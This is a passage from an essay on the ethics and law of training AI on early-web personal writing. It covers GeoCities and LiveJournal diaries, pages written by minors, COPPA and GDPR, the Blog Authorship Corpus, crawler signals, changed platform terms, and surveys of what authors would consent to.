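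Scale alone doesn't explain why AI developers would owe personal web writers more than a novelist owes the people whose diaries she studied. A novelist who studies two hundred diaries borrows far more from each one than a model does. Selling the result doesn't explain it either, since the novelist also sells her book.

Ownership is a more promising difference between novelists and AI companies. When a novelist adopts the speech of LiveJournal, other novelists can learn it from the book. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers to train competing models on a chatbot's answers, which gives the companies a claim to control imitation that the diarists never had. A company might want that control because, as Liu and colleagues' smaller models show, training on one model's answers can pass on more than their subject matter. Developers can correctly reply that customers accept the terms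 before using the product, while the diarists set no terms for their readers, but teenagers on a free host in 1999 could hardly have set any. Defenders of open access can be consistent by opposing restrictions on training with either diaries or chatbot answers.

A different worry is that the model speaks to millions of people in a manner that belonged to someone else. A diary is affecting partly because the person who wrote "I cried on the bus" did cry on the bus. When a chatbot uses the same tone to tell a lonely user that it knows how that feels, it benefits from trust that people earned by meaning what they wrote. This seems a good objection to the chatbot's behaviour, but the chatbot misleads the user, not the diary's author. A developer could address it without removing any diaries, by teaching the model in post-training not to claim experiences it hasn't had.

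Professional writers tend to object to AI training as a use of their work. In The New Republic's *I Didn't Realize How Much AI Chatbots Were Stealing My Work*, a journalist describes ranking in the top 5% on In the Weights, a website that scores how prominent people are in the main chatbots. The journalist took the score as a sign of how much of their reporting the companies had used. It may equally reflect how often other people mention the journalist, since a model can learn a name from those mentions without learning anything from the journalist's own writing.

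The journalist's real complaint is that reporting took years of badly paid work and others are now getting rich from it, which holds whatever the score is. That gives reporters a claim that few diarists share, though the diarists' writing may also have made the product more valuable. The article also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who says that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". If he is right, the claim belongs to everyone whose language and knowledge went into the corpus, and bloggers have no special standing.

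### Whether a voice can belong to a group

LiveJournal diarists picked up their style from one another, and from song lyrics, television and the notes they passed in class, so no single blogger invented it. Copyright doesn't cover style, and if this one belongs to anyone, it belongs to the diarists as a group.

Some groups have conventions distinctive enough to recognise in a model's output. In 2023 WIRED reported that fan-fiction readers had found Omegaverse terms in text generated by Sudowrite, a writing tool built on OpenAI's models. The Omegaverse is a mostly erotic genre that sorts characters into alphas, betas and omegas. It developed almost entirely in fan fiction, so the readers concluded that the model had learned from their stories. Many objected, partly because fan-fiction writers share their work for free and generally disapprove of people who profit from it.

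In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups* (2019), the philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl give a reason to take such objections seriously. A couple's pet names mean something partly because other people don't use them, and a stranger who used them would be intruding even though nobody owns the words. Nguyen and Strohl argue that shared practices can create a similar intimacy in larger groups, which gives a group some say over whether outsiders use those practices.

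The argument works for a circle of friends with its own slang, and it has some force for fan-fiction communities. It works badly for four million bloggers, because most of them shared no practices beyond blogging itself. The groups with the best claim to a voice are therefore small, and small groups have the least effect on how a chatbot normally talks. Their conventions mostly appear when a user asks for them, as Sudowrite's users did. A developer could respect such a community's request, for example to leave its archive out of the training data, with very little loss to the model's general abilities.

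Developers have a strong reply even to the small groups. Every group's manner came partly from outsiders, and outsiders have always learned from it. A group would also need a way to decide, and the archivists' experience with trans and queer pages suggests that its members would disagree. Some gay writers on GeoCities' WestHollywood pages might want nothing to do with a chatbot. Others might be pleased if a 15-year-old who is afraid to talk to anyone at home got an answer that sounded like people who had been through it. If the objectors could decide for everyone, that teenager would instead get an answer shaped by clinics and newspapers.

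The authors' defenders can make their best case while conceding most of this. People learn manners of speech from each other without permission, and a faint influence on a model's style gives nobody a veto. But a chatbot's values also depend on the company's employees and contractors, who choose which of the model's possible characters to bring out. They might keep the diarists' warmth while training away their anger at school or the police. The diarists had no part in that decision, and even unanimous consent in 1999 to let a machine learn from their pages would not have covered it.

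## Pages written by children and teenagers

Many of the diarists were children in 1999, so they could not have given valid consent even if a company had asked. Their age weakens some of the arguments for using old pages but not others. It also makes some laws relevant that don't protect adult authors.

### How much of the writing came from minors

The best early figures come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law and investigated GeoCities in the late 1990s. According to its formal complaint, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998), about 200,000 members were between 3 and 15 years old in December 1997, and about 50,000 were under 13 in May 1998. GeoCities had more than 1.8 million members by mid-1998 and fewer in December 1997, so the 3-to-15 group made up at least a tenth of the membership. Parents presumably made the pages of three-year-old members.

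GeoCities advertised its EnchantedForest neighbourhood as the "KIDS" area, "[a] community for and by kids". The neighbourhood had about 40,300 home pages in May 1998, and its GeoKidz Club offered games, message boards and help with HTML. If each GeoCities member had one page, at least about 9,700 children under 13 must have put theirs in other neighbourhoods, among pages by adults.

Teenagers created most of the blogs on the diary services that came next. Writers Write's *Most Blogs Are Never Seen and Never Updated* (2003) reports the Perseus survey's finding that 13- to 19-year-olds had created 51.5% of hosted blogs, though some of them were already 18 or 19. Children aged 10 to 12 had created another 55,500.

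In 2005 the communication researcher Denise Sevick Bortree published an ethnographic study of teenage girls' weblogs. The girls used the same page to keep up with close friends and to present themselves to a wider public, and they found it hard to do both at once.

*The Internet Sad Boi Journals* (Knechtel, 2024) describes a similar mixture from personal experience. Knechtel started a LiveJournal at fifteen, in June 2001, hoping to share thoughts and poems with like-minded people. Users could find each other by searching for shared interests. Knechtel and friends often misspelled words on purpose because they enjoyed looking as vapid as adults seemed to think teenagers were, a joke that friends understood but a stranger could easily miss.

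### The GeoCities case and COPPA

Children who joined GeoCities filled in the same application form as adults, giving their name, postcode, email address, gender and date of birth. GeoCities promised never to pass this information on without permission. The FTC alleged that the company had sold, rented or otherwise disclosed members' information, including children's, to outside firms that used it for advertising. It also alleged that GeoCities had misled children about who ran the GeoKidz Club and some contests. Volunteers on the site ran these, and collected and kept the children's names, ages and email addresses.

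GeoCities settled in 1998 without admitting a violation, in what the FTC called its first internet privacy case. The company agreed to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children 12 and under. It also agreed to notify the parents of existing members that age, and to delete those children's information unless a parent let the company keep it. It had to ask firms that had already received members' information to delete it. The FTC later made the order final.

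The case was about the application form, and the FTC did not object to children's home pages being open to the whole web. But the order dealt with a problem that developers now face on a much larger scale. Once a company has passed on a child's data, deleting its own copy is not enough to put things right.

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) later in 1998, and the FTC's rule under it took effect in April 2000. The rule requires websites aimed at children under 13, and other sites that know they are collecting personal information from them, to get a parent's verifiable consent first. Letting a child publish personal information counts as collecting it, so a host covered by the rule needed a parent's permission before an eleven-year-old could put her name and school on a home page.

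Some hosts ignored the requirement for a parent's agreement. Xanga told children under 13 that they couldn't join, but let them open accounts even when they gave a birth date that showed their age. It paid a million dollars in 2006 to settle the FTC's charges, which covered 1.7 million such accounts over five years. Old crawls may therefore include diaries from accounts that children should not have been able to open without a parent's agreement.

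The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A site must now get separate parental consent before it discloses a child's personal information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In the commentary published with the amendments, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the FTC writes that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. A children's site therefore can't sell its users' posts to an AI company with only a parent's general consent. The FTC also barred sites from keeping children's information indefinitely.

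The amendments do very little for old diaries. *FTC's COPPA Rule Changes Include AI Training Consent Requirement* (2025), a law firm's article in Data Protection Report, points out that the commission didn't explain whether the consent requirement applies to data collected before the new rule, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after a model has trained on the data.

COPPA also never covered a fifteen-year-old on LiveJournal. It governs information that a site collects from a child, and a crawler that copies an old page from a mirror probably isn't collecting anything from a child. The law gives its rights to parents and has no provision for children to take over the decision when they grow up, although only the grown child is in a position to make that decision for pages from the early web.

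### Regulators elsewhere

European law comes closer to recognising that child authors grow up. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have personal data erased. As Mackinnon explains, they can use it when the data has become irrelevant or inaccurate, or does harm that no public benefit outweighs. According to the regulation's introductory notes, someone who, as a child, agreed to the use of their data without fully understanding the risks can still use the right as an adult.

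Whether a developer may train on the diary at all is less clear. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities agreed that developers can sometimes train on personal data without consent, if they have a legitimate interest that people's rights don't override. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this permission into the GDPR. The GDPR calls for particular care in weighing that interest against people's rights "where the data subject is a child". The diarist was a child when she wrote the page but is an adult when a developer copies it, and the wording doesn't specify which age counts.

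Companies have tended to go by the account holder's present age when deciding whose posts to train on. In September 2024 Meta's privacy director told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company left out Australian minors' accounts, but couldn't say whether it had used old posts by adults who had joined as children. When Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in 2025, it also left out accounts belonging to people under 18. A rule based on present age protects hardly any of the early web's young authors, because even the youngest are now in their twenties.

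Brazil's data protection authority temporarily stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' data in July 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024), whose research had preceded the decision, told a UN committee that the authority had based it partly on the risk to children and partly on what people expected when they posted. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August after Meta accepted conditions, but kept it for minors' data. Australia's parliament gave its privacy regulator until 10 December 2026 to put a Children's Online Privacy Code in place. The code is for online services that children are likely to use, so it may not apply to a developer that copies a defunct home page.

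### 8,240 teenagers in a research corpus

In August 2004 Jonathan Schler, Moshe Koppel and colleagues collected the posts of 19,320 bloggers from blogger.com to study how writing varies with age and gender. *The Blog Authorship Corpus* holds 681,288 posts and over 140 million words. Of these bloggers, 8,240 (43%) were between 13 and 17. The researchers chose equal numbers of males and females in each age group, so this figure doesn't measure the share of teenagers among bloggers in general. If the teenagers wrote as much as the average blogger in the corpus, they contributed about 60 million words.

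If the teenagers gave their true ages, they were all under 18 when the researchers collected the posts, so minors wrote everything in those files. Each file name includes an identification number and the age, gender, line of work and star sign from the blogger's profile. The researchers stripped the formatting and replaced links with a placeholder. In their description of the corpus, they don't mention removing names from the posts or asking the bloggers' permission.

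The Blog Authorship Corpus was released for anyone to use in non-commercial research, and others have since copied it. One copy, *blog_authorship_corpus*, is on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. It includes the age, gender, job and star sign of each post's author. The section of its page on personal and sensitive information contains only the words "More Information Needed".

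Recent projects have used language models to imitate the bloggers. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) uses up to three sample posts from each of 1,000 of the bloggers to generate text in their styles and test whether detectors can recognise it as machine-written. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) gave an open model neutral summaries of posts by 50 of the bloggers and had it write the posts in each blogger's style. Sawant chose the bloggers by how much they had written, not by age, so some may well have been teenagers.

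The imitations were poor. Sawant measured them with software trained to judge whether two texts have the same author. The average similarity was 0.756 between posts by the same blogger and 0.626 between posts by different bloggers. Imitations that drew on the blogger's own writing averaged between 0.494 and 0.508, so they resembled the blogger's posts less than another blogger's posts did. A stronger model might do better, but this is some reassurance for anyone afraid that a chatbot could pass for their teenage self.

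The corpus is a clearer example of reuse than anything in Common Crawl because it includes the bloggers' ages. The researchers needed the ages for their study, and every later user could have removed the teenagers' posts with a few lines of code. Sawant's release instead includes the posts of 200 bloggers, so anyone who wants their writing deleted has one more copy to trace.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

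LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images, which the German non-profit LAION released for training image models. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in it, some of them from personal blogs and photo-sharing sites. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photos of Australian children in the same dataset. One photo's caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Another photo came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it wouldn't appear in searches.

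These are counts of photos, some of which show more than one child, and they are little help in estimating the total in the dataset. Human Rights Watch had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 images, so the 170 Brazilian photos made up at least 2.9% of what it reviewed. But it didn't describe those images as a random sample, so the percentage can't reliably be applied to the other 5.85 billion.

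Many of the photos had been seen by few people, and Human Rights Watch couldn't find them through an ordinary online search. Some dated back to the mid-1990s, according to PetaPixel's *Brazilian Children's Photos and Personal Details Found in AI Training Data Set* (2024). LAION took its links from Common Crawl's archive, so the photos are good evidence that crawlers reached obscure family pages whose owners thought only relatives would visit.

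LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the photos. It disputed that models could reproduce personal data exactly, and argued that the best protection was for children and their guardians to take the pictures off the web. Deleting a photo breaks LAION's link to it but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A child also can't delete a picture that a school or photographer posted.

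At the end of August 2024 LAION released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, from which it says it removed the data that Human Rights Watch had supplied. The 2,236 links mentioned in news reports were separate from that data and led to suspected child abuse images, as The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* explains. Human Rights Watch welcomed the removal but noted that it couldn't undo the training of models on the photos in the earlier version, and that outsiders can't inspect AI companies' private datasets.

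The danger to these children differs from the danger to a diarist, since most of them were the subjects of a page rather than its authors. Human Rights Watch's main fear was sexual deepfakes, and at least 85 Brazilian girls had reported classmates for making them. Those classmates had used photos from the girls' own social media accounts, and the reports don't trace any deepfake to a picture in LAION-5B. Old text can't hurt anyone in this way, so the case bears on diaries mainly because it shows how private pages get collected and how little a developer can do once a model has trained on them.

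### What childhood changes

Neither children nor adults in 1999 foresaw language models. But an adult who publishes a page takes responsibility for some consequences that nobody can predict, and children generally can't bind themselves in that way. In most American states, people who signed a contract as minors can cancel it before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterward. The terms of use that a fourteen-year-old accepted on a free host are therefore poor evidence that the adult she became has agreed to anything.

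This defeats the version of the permission argument that relies on the authors' agreement, but not the EFF's version, which doesn't rely on it. The novelist who read two hundred LiveJournals was also reading teenagers' writing, and few people would object. It therefore isn't wrong to learn from a page just because a child wrote it. But developers can't use the child's agreement as an excuse, and they have more reason to worry about harm, since children reveal things that adults would hold back.

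Children also have an interest in being heard, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects their freedom of expression as well as their privacy. A sixteen-year-old who wrote a popular guide to HTML in 1999 wanted strangers to use it, and a rule that treats it as a childish mistake shows her little respect. The objection to training is strongest for a nine-year-old's page or a teenager's diary, and weak for a guide like hers.

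Adults feel differently about the pages they made as children. In The New World's *I thought my teenage years would last for ever*, a columnist describes keeping public blogs about school, circus classes and indie music between the ages of 12 and 15. The French platform that hosted them closed in 2023, and the columnist was crestfallen to find them gone, then grateful that the Wayback Machine had saved more than a dozen snapshots. Mackinnon, reviewing work on queer and trans archives, found that others have changed their names or lives and would be glad to see their pages disappear.

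People who treasure an old page may still object to a company using it. Knechtel republished LiveJournal entries written between the ages of 15 and 18 alongside new essays about them, to "claim agency over the type of story" they told. Two school friends had once written about Knechtel in their university application essays. They meant it kindly, but Knechtel felt exploited because they seemed to have gained more from the story than Knechtel had. A diarist could feel much the same about an AI company that used her diary.

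AI training can also make old pages harder to preserve. A columnist for The New World reports that more than 20 news outlets began blocking the Wayback Machine in 2026 because AI developers were using its copies. If blogging services did the same, adults could lose the archive that preserves what they wrote as teenagers.

A woman of thirty-eight can reasonably decide what happens to a page she wrote at fifteen, even if she has forgotten her wishes at the time or now finds them silly. She lives with the consequences, and people already make such decisions about their school reports and childhood letters. She can't decide for the friends she wrote about, who were usually children too.

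### Three possible rules

A developer could leave out everything that minors seem to have written, include it with the identifying details removed, or let the authors, now adults, decide whether to include it.

Leaving it out protects people who couldn't agree, and on the estimates in the last section it would cost a model very little, at least for the early web. The usual objection is that age is hard to detect. One early attempt to sort LiveJournal users into over and under 18 did no better than always guessing the larger group. The Blog Authorship Corpus makes the task look easier than it is, because it contains nobody aged 18 to 22. Current models would probably do much better, but even a good detector makes many mistakes when few of the pages are by minors. The share of flagged pages that minors really wrote is

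precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of all pages that minors wrote, s is the share of minors' pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of adults' pages that it flags by mistake. Suppose it catches 90% of minors' pages and wrongly flags 10% of adults'. On a diary service where minors wrote half the pages, 90% of the flagged pages would really be theirs. In a general collection where they wrote one page in twenty, the figure would be 32%, and the developer would discard 14% of the collection to remove most of that twentieth.

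An adult whose blog is wrongly flagged as a minor's and dropped from a corpus loses almost nothing. But a detector might mostly flag adults who write informally or in a second language, which would repeat the kind of exclusion that Dodge and colleagues found in C4's blocklist. Developers could avoid much of the guesswork by starting with pages that already indicate the author's age. EnchantedForest pages have the neighbourhood's name in their addresses, many bloggers stated their age, and the Blog Authorship Corpus labels every author's age. This would miss many minors and remove some pages that parents and volunteers wrote, but it would take little work, and most of the pages removed would be by minors.

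The other objection is that without these pages the record of childhood would come from parents, teachers, doctors and novelists. Removing them from an archive would be a serious loss, because historians have few other sources for what a thirteen-year-old thought in 1999. Leaving them out of training is less serious, since that doesn't remove them from any archive and recent teenage writing is plentiful. The loss would grow if developers applied the rule to writing from every period, because teenagers who asked a chatbot for help would then get answers from a model that had learned how teenagers talk mostly from adults.

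Removing identifying details keeps the children's account and reduces the risk of exposure. It works well for email addresses and phone numbers but badly for diaries, where a school, a band and a friend's first name can together identify a girl to anyone who was there, even if no single detail is sensitive. The CommonPool audit suggests that cleaning software would probably miss many such details. Removing them also doesn't help someone who objects to the use itself. It is most useful for pages whose authors' ages nobody can establish.

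Letting the grown author choose fits best with how the law treats other commitments made in childhood. But most authors will never hear that they have a choice, so the developer still has to decide what to do with the pages of those who don't answer. For an adult's page, one could argue that silence means the original decision to publish still stands. A child's decision carries less weight, which is a reason to leave the diary out until its author asks to include it. The developer would lose a few thousand tokens, and the author could change her mind at any time, whereas training on the page is hard to undo.

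The case for waiting is strongest for children under 13 and for any teenager's diary. It is weaker for a seventeen-year-old's film reviews, where removing the contact details is probably enough. The law sets no single age limit. COPPA protects children until 13, while the GDPR sets 16 as the default age of consent for online services but lets countries lower it to 13. Meta used 18 when it chose which Europeans' posts to train on. A developer could instead consider the writer's age together with how private the subject is, and require less evidence that a child wrote the page if it is about a divorce than if it is about model trains.

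## Consent asked for decades later

A developer who wants to let the author decide as an adult has to find her first. The email address on a diary from 2003 probably came from a school, university or internet provider that closed the account long ago. If she has forgotten her password, the reset link goes to the same closed account. Her host may have shut down, as GeoCities did. Some authors have died, and others signed with a nickname that only their friends could match to a person.

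AI agents could now find many of the writers who are still alive. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, searching for the people who wrote half a million blogs would cost at most two million dollars, which a large developer could easily pay. But the developer would then have a list matching old diaries to real names, and Lin and colleagues were strictest about re-identification. A message asking for consent could harm a pseudonymous diarist more than the training would.

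Even an author who replies can consent only for herself. A diary kept through high school may mention dozens of friends, relatives and teachers, mostly by first name. Two thirds of the bloggers in Viégas's survey almost never asked permission before writing about someone. The author may be the only person who knows who "Jess from band" was, so a developer would need her help to contact Jess, who might refuse.

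Instead of asking authors for consent, developers, platforms and regulators have therefore relied on signals to crawlers, the terms that users accepted, and what people could reasonably expect. Some people also try to work out what the authors would have said if asked.

### Signals to crawlers

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website (Illyes, *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*). Search engines adopted it, and it worked informally for decades before becoming a formal standard. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) presents it as a way for "service owners" to control crawlers' access to their content. But a draft of the same standard says that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so crawlers are free to ignore them.

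Whoever runs the server controls its robots.txt file, so most bloggers on free hosts couldn't edit it. Nobody in 2004 wrote one with language models in mind.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues measured how site owners' signals changed once the owners had language models in mind. They studied about 14,000 web domains from three training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Some were the corpora's largest sources, and 10,000 were drawn at random. The team used the Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

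In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one major AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The jump came right after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could block separately. Owners also treated search differently from AI training. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while sites holding only 1.0% blocked Google's search crawler.

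Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a site without restrictions has consented. Their figures suggest that it hasn't, because so many owners refused as soon as they had a way to refuse only AI. More than nine tenths of the tokens in the full corpora were still unrestricted in April 2024, but that probably reflects who was paying attention as much as who agreed. A blog whose author left in 2004 has nobody checking its settings, whereas news sites employ people to watch for such things, and their share of restricted tokens rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

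Owners also refuse consent outside robots.txt. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, audited CommonPool, the collection of captioned images in which Hong's team had found passports and résumés. They searched nearly 48 million images with English captions for copyright notices in the caption, the picture and the file's hidden metadata. They found notices on 2.55% of the images, which suggests about 122 million in the whole collection. Few images had notices in more than one of these places, so a developer who checked only the captions would have found about one notice in twelve. The 50 largest sources supplied about 45% of the images, and 60% of those images came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

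The audit covers images, but old text has a similar problem. CommonPool's curators kept the address of each image file but discarded the address of the page that displayed it, so the record lost anything the page's owner had written there about copying. Lee and colleagues also had to treat whoever put an image on a page as its owner, because tracing the real owner is extremely difficult. The same difficulty arises when a crawler finds a GeoCities diary on a mirror, because someone other than the diarist wrote the mirror's terms.

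The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to design something better since January 2025. When its working group asked for final comments on a first version that September, several participants raised basic objections. They argued that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a little like refusing the Python programming language, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group then began defining preferences by what a developer does with the content.

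The newest draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), defines separate categories for training a generative model, for feeding content to a model while it answers, and for search. A site can allow or disallow each one. If it does neither, the preference counts as "unknown", and the draft sets no default for what a developer should do. The draft carries a notice that it doesn't reflect the group's consensus. The listing for Keller and Thomson's 2025 draft gave August 2026 as the target for finishing. According to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, by early October nobody had put the system into use beyond its authors' demonstrations.

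Every page whose author left before 2025 would be "unknown" under this system, and its rule for combining preferences could make matters worse. A use is allowed if at least one party allows it and nobody disallows it. So if the operator of a GeoCities mirror allowed training, the system would allow training on a diary hosted there, even though the diary's author had left no signal because none existed at the time. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only what the server's operator has stated, and a developer who took that warning seriously would ignore the mirror operator's permission.

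Most diaries carry no notice of what their authors wanted, but a blogger in 2004 had several ways to leave one. LiveJournal had a setting that asked search engines not to index a journal. Some authors wrote "please don't copy" or "feel free to use this" at the foot of the page. Since late 2002, Creative Commons had offered free licences that let authors permit copying on conditions such as credit or no commercial use. A developer should give these notices more weight than anything the host or a mirror added later, because they come from the author and were on the page when the author left it.

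### Terms that changed after the author left

Platforms often claim a kind of consent through their terms of use. Users license their posts to the platform when they sign up, and the platform later changes the terms to cover AI training.

Meta announced such a change in June 2024, covering public posts, photos and captions on Facebook and Instagram, some of them very old. It told the Australian inquiry that it had used adults' public posts going back to 2007. European users received a notice and could object. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a 2026 student note in the Texas Law Review, reports that American users got no special notice and had no way to opt out. According to the note, people who had joined years earlier had granted a licence in return for using the platform, and now had to grant a wider one or leave.

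Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025), in *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, interviewed 20 Latin American Instagram users, half of them living in the EU, about the change. The researchers showed each person up to ten kinds of their own posts and asked how acceptable it was for Meta to train on each. Sixteen of the 20 hadn't known what Meta did with personal data. Only three of the ten in the EU were even somewhat aware of the change, and they had heard of it in the news.

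Participants asked whether accepting Instagram's terms in 2011 bound them for ever. One said of an old post that Instagram would "just come back to it now and start using it", and was uneasy about pictures of "us as teenagers kissing". Photos of landscapes, food and pets bothered people much less. The researchers explained Meta's policy during the interviews and offered to help people opt out, which may have heightened the alarm. Interviews with 20 volunteers can't show how common these views are, but it is fair to ask how long consent lasts, however few people do.

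Participants always found it unacceptable to train on posts that showed other people, especially when those people were minors or had died. One said she could agree for herself but not for her mother and grandparents, who were in the same photograph. Objecting had a similar limit, since Meta warned people who used its objection form that it might still use pictures of them that others had posted.

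Other hosts have tried to sell their users' posts. In February 2024, 404 Media reported that Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, was preparing to supply them to OpenAI and Midjourney. Automattic then added an opt-out setting, so users who did nothing were included. According to internal messages that 404 Media saw, Tumblr staff had compiled a batch of posts that wrongly included some from private or deleted blogs. This suggests that even deleting a blog didn't guarantee that its posts would be left out.

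Photobucket started in 2003 and hosted the pictures that people put on their MySpace pages. In April 2024 its chief executive told Reuters that it was negotiating with several technology companies to license its 13 billion photos and videos, at between five cents and a dollar per photo. Former users sued that December, alleging among other things that Photobucket treated inactive account-holders who ignored its emails as having accepted the new terms.

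American courts often enforce changed terms on the theory that people who keep using a service have agreed to them. That theory doesn't cover someone who stopped using the service in 2004, and a notice emailed to an address she has abandoned won't reach her. In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms so that it can train AI on data it already has.

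The Texas note proposes that states list training on users' posts without their specific, informed consent as a deceptive trade practice. That would stop a platform from treating silence as consent. It would also keep nearly all abandoned blogs out of training data, since their authors aren't there to opt in, and the note doesn't consider whether that would be a loss.

Terms of service do have one use here, because they come with accounts, and some Blogger and LiveJournal accounts still have working email addresses. Google could write to the owner of a Blogger blog and ask about posts from 2004, but a company that crawled the same blog from outside couldn't.

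### "Reasonable expectations" in EU law

EU data protection law allows a company to rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent. Whether it can do so depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect such use of their data at the time and in the context in which the company collected it.

In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's national authorities, listed several factors to consider under this test. They include whether the data was public, whether the person had any relationship with the company, the context and source of the data, the source's privacy settings, and whether people knew their data was online.

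For the 2003 diary, only the first of these clearly favours a developer, because the page was open. The diarist has no relationship with the developer, and her host may have offered no settings beyond a password for the whole blog. If a mirror republished the diary after the host closed, she may believe it vanished years ago. Her friend's parents may never have known that a sentence about their divorce was online. It is hard to see how people can reasonably expect a use of something they don't know exists.

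The wording about time helps her less than it seems to, because a crawler collects the page in 2026, not when she wrote it. A company could therefore argue, as it could under contextual integrity, that everyone now expects pages to be used for training. The Board's point about awareness is the best answer, because what people generally expect of the web is weak evidence about a particular page that its author has forgotten.

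So far the decisions have favored Meta. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, let the company go ahead with the training in May 2025 after it improved its notices and objection form. The same month, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the training. The court gave weight to Meta's using only public posts, announcing its plans, and letting users object or hide their posts beforehand.

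Meta could do those things because its users have accounts with it. A developer that takes a defunct blog from Common Crawl's archive has nobody to notify. The Board also suggested safeguards for scraped data, such as excluding sites whose owners object through robots.txt and keeping a list of people who have opted out, but these again protect people who know they have something to protect. The regulation doesn't cover dead people's data, which it leaves to national law.

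### What people say when someone asks

Most people asked about training on others' work say companies should get permission. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 people who research or build AI, using answers collected in 2025. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train on copyrighted material without explicit consent and 4% were in favour. Among the practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour.

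Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in one another's surveys, and most respondents were European. The figures don't describe any country's population, but a moderately unrepresentative sample wouldn't reverse a split of 90% to 4%. The wording of the question is a bigger limitation, because people who hear "copyrighted material" probably think of novels and songs, though the law protects a home page in the same way. Someone among the 90% who want companies to ask could still say yes.

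Interviews give a better idea of how authors might answer. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews of about an hour each with 33 novelists, poets, essayists, fan-fiction writers and others in the United States and Canada. The researchers looked for variety in genre, income and attitudes to AI, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

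Many of the writers accepted that others would learn from them, and one called this being "a link in the creative chain". Several were ambivalent or positive about training. One novelist was thrilled to have influenced how a machine thinks, and two writers from under-represented racial groups wanted their work included because the models needed more diversity. A poet would have been much more interested in opting in if someone had explained what the model was for. Some, mainly those who lived by their writing, wanted payment. Others found the amounts too small to matter, and a journalist who writes novels didn't want "a check for 23 cents".

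When the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed mentioned an audience or a reader, they always meant people. As far as anyone can tell, the early web's authors did too. But the interviewed writers disagreed about what this meant for AI training. Some saw it as a new way of reaching people, and others as a use they had never written for.

Writers also disagreed about old work. The poet who wanted an explanation would worry less about pieces that had already served their purpose. A novelist didn't want early books to fix a style that was still changing. An essayist who had written throughout a gender transition was happy for people to read the old essays online, with their dates visible, but feared that a model would strip out that context and that someone might use the result against trans people. That fear fits a teenage diary better than a novel, because a private person's page can become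 more sensitive with age, while a professional's work becomes less valuable.

Some people with old-fashioned home pages have no objection to AI training. Silas Brown is a programmer who has published code and essays on a personal site for many years. In *Why I don't mind training "AI"*, Brown compares the effect of one article on a model to the effect on a toddler of seeing a stranger across the street. Brown wants the writing to be useful and doesn't much mind if a company profits from it.

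Brown makes an exception for private messages, because they contain things that other people have confided. Taking even a tiny chance that a model would repeat one seems reckless. An open diary falls between Brown's essays and these messages, since anyone could read it but it is full of what friends said at lunch. By Brown's reasoning, a diarist who was relaxed about her own secrets should still hesitate to let a model train on what her friends told her.

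The argument over Bluesky in late 2024 showed how authors can react when they are still around to notice that their writing has been collected. Daniel van Strien, a machine-learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts for research and model training. Users were furious. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* reports that many had left X, formerly Twitter, because it trained AI on their posts. Van Strien took the dataset down and apologised, saying it had "violated principles of transparency and consent". Bluesky said it hoped to find a way for users to tell outsiders whether they consented, though it couldn't make outsiders obey.

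Hugging Face also has a copy of the Blog Authorship Corpus, which includes posts by thousands of teenagers. Those posts are more personal than most of what appears on Bluesky, but the dataset has caused far less outcry, most likely because hardly any of the bloggers know about it. The lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that the people who wrote old pages don't mind.

### What the author would have said

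If nobody can ask the diarist, it may be enough that she would have agreed. Doctors reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient, because nearly everyone would want the operation and waiting could kill her. But if her family knows that she refuses blood transfusions, her own wishes override the assumption that she wants what most people want.

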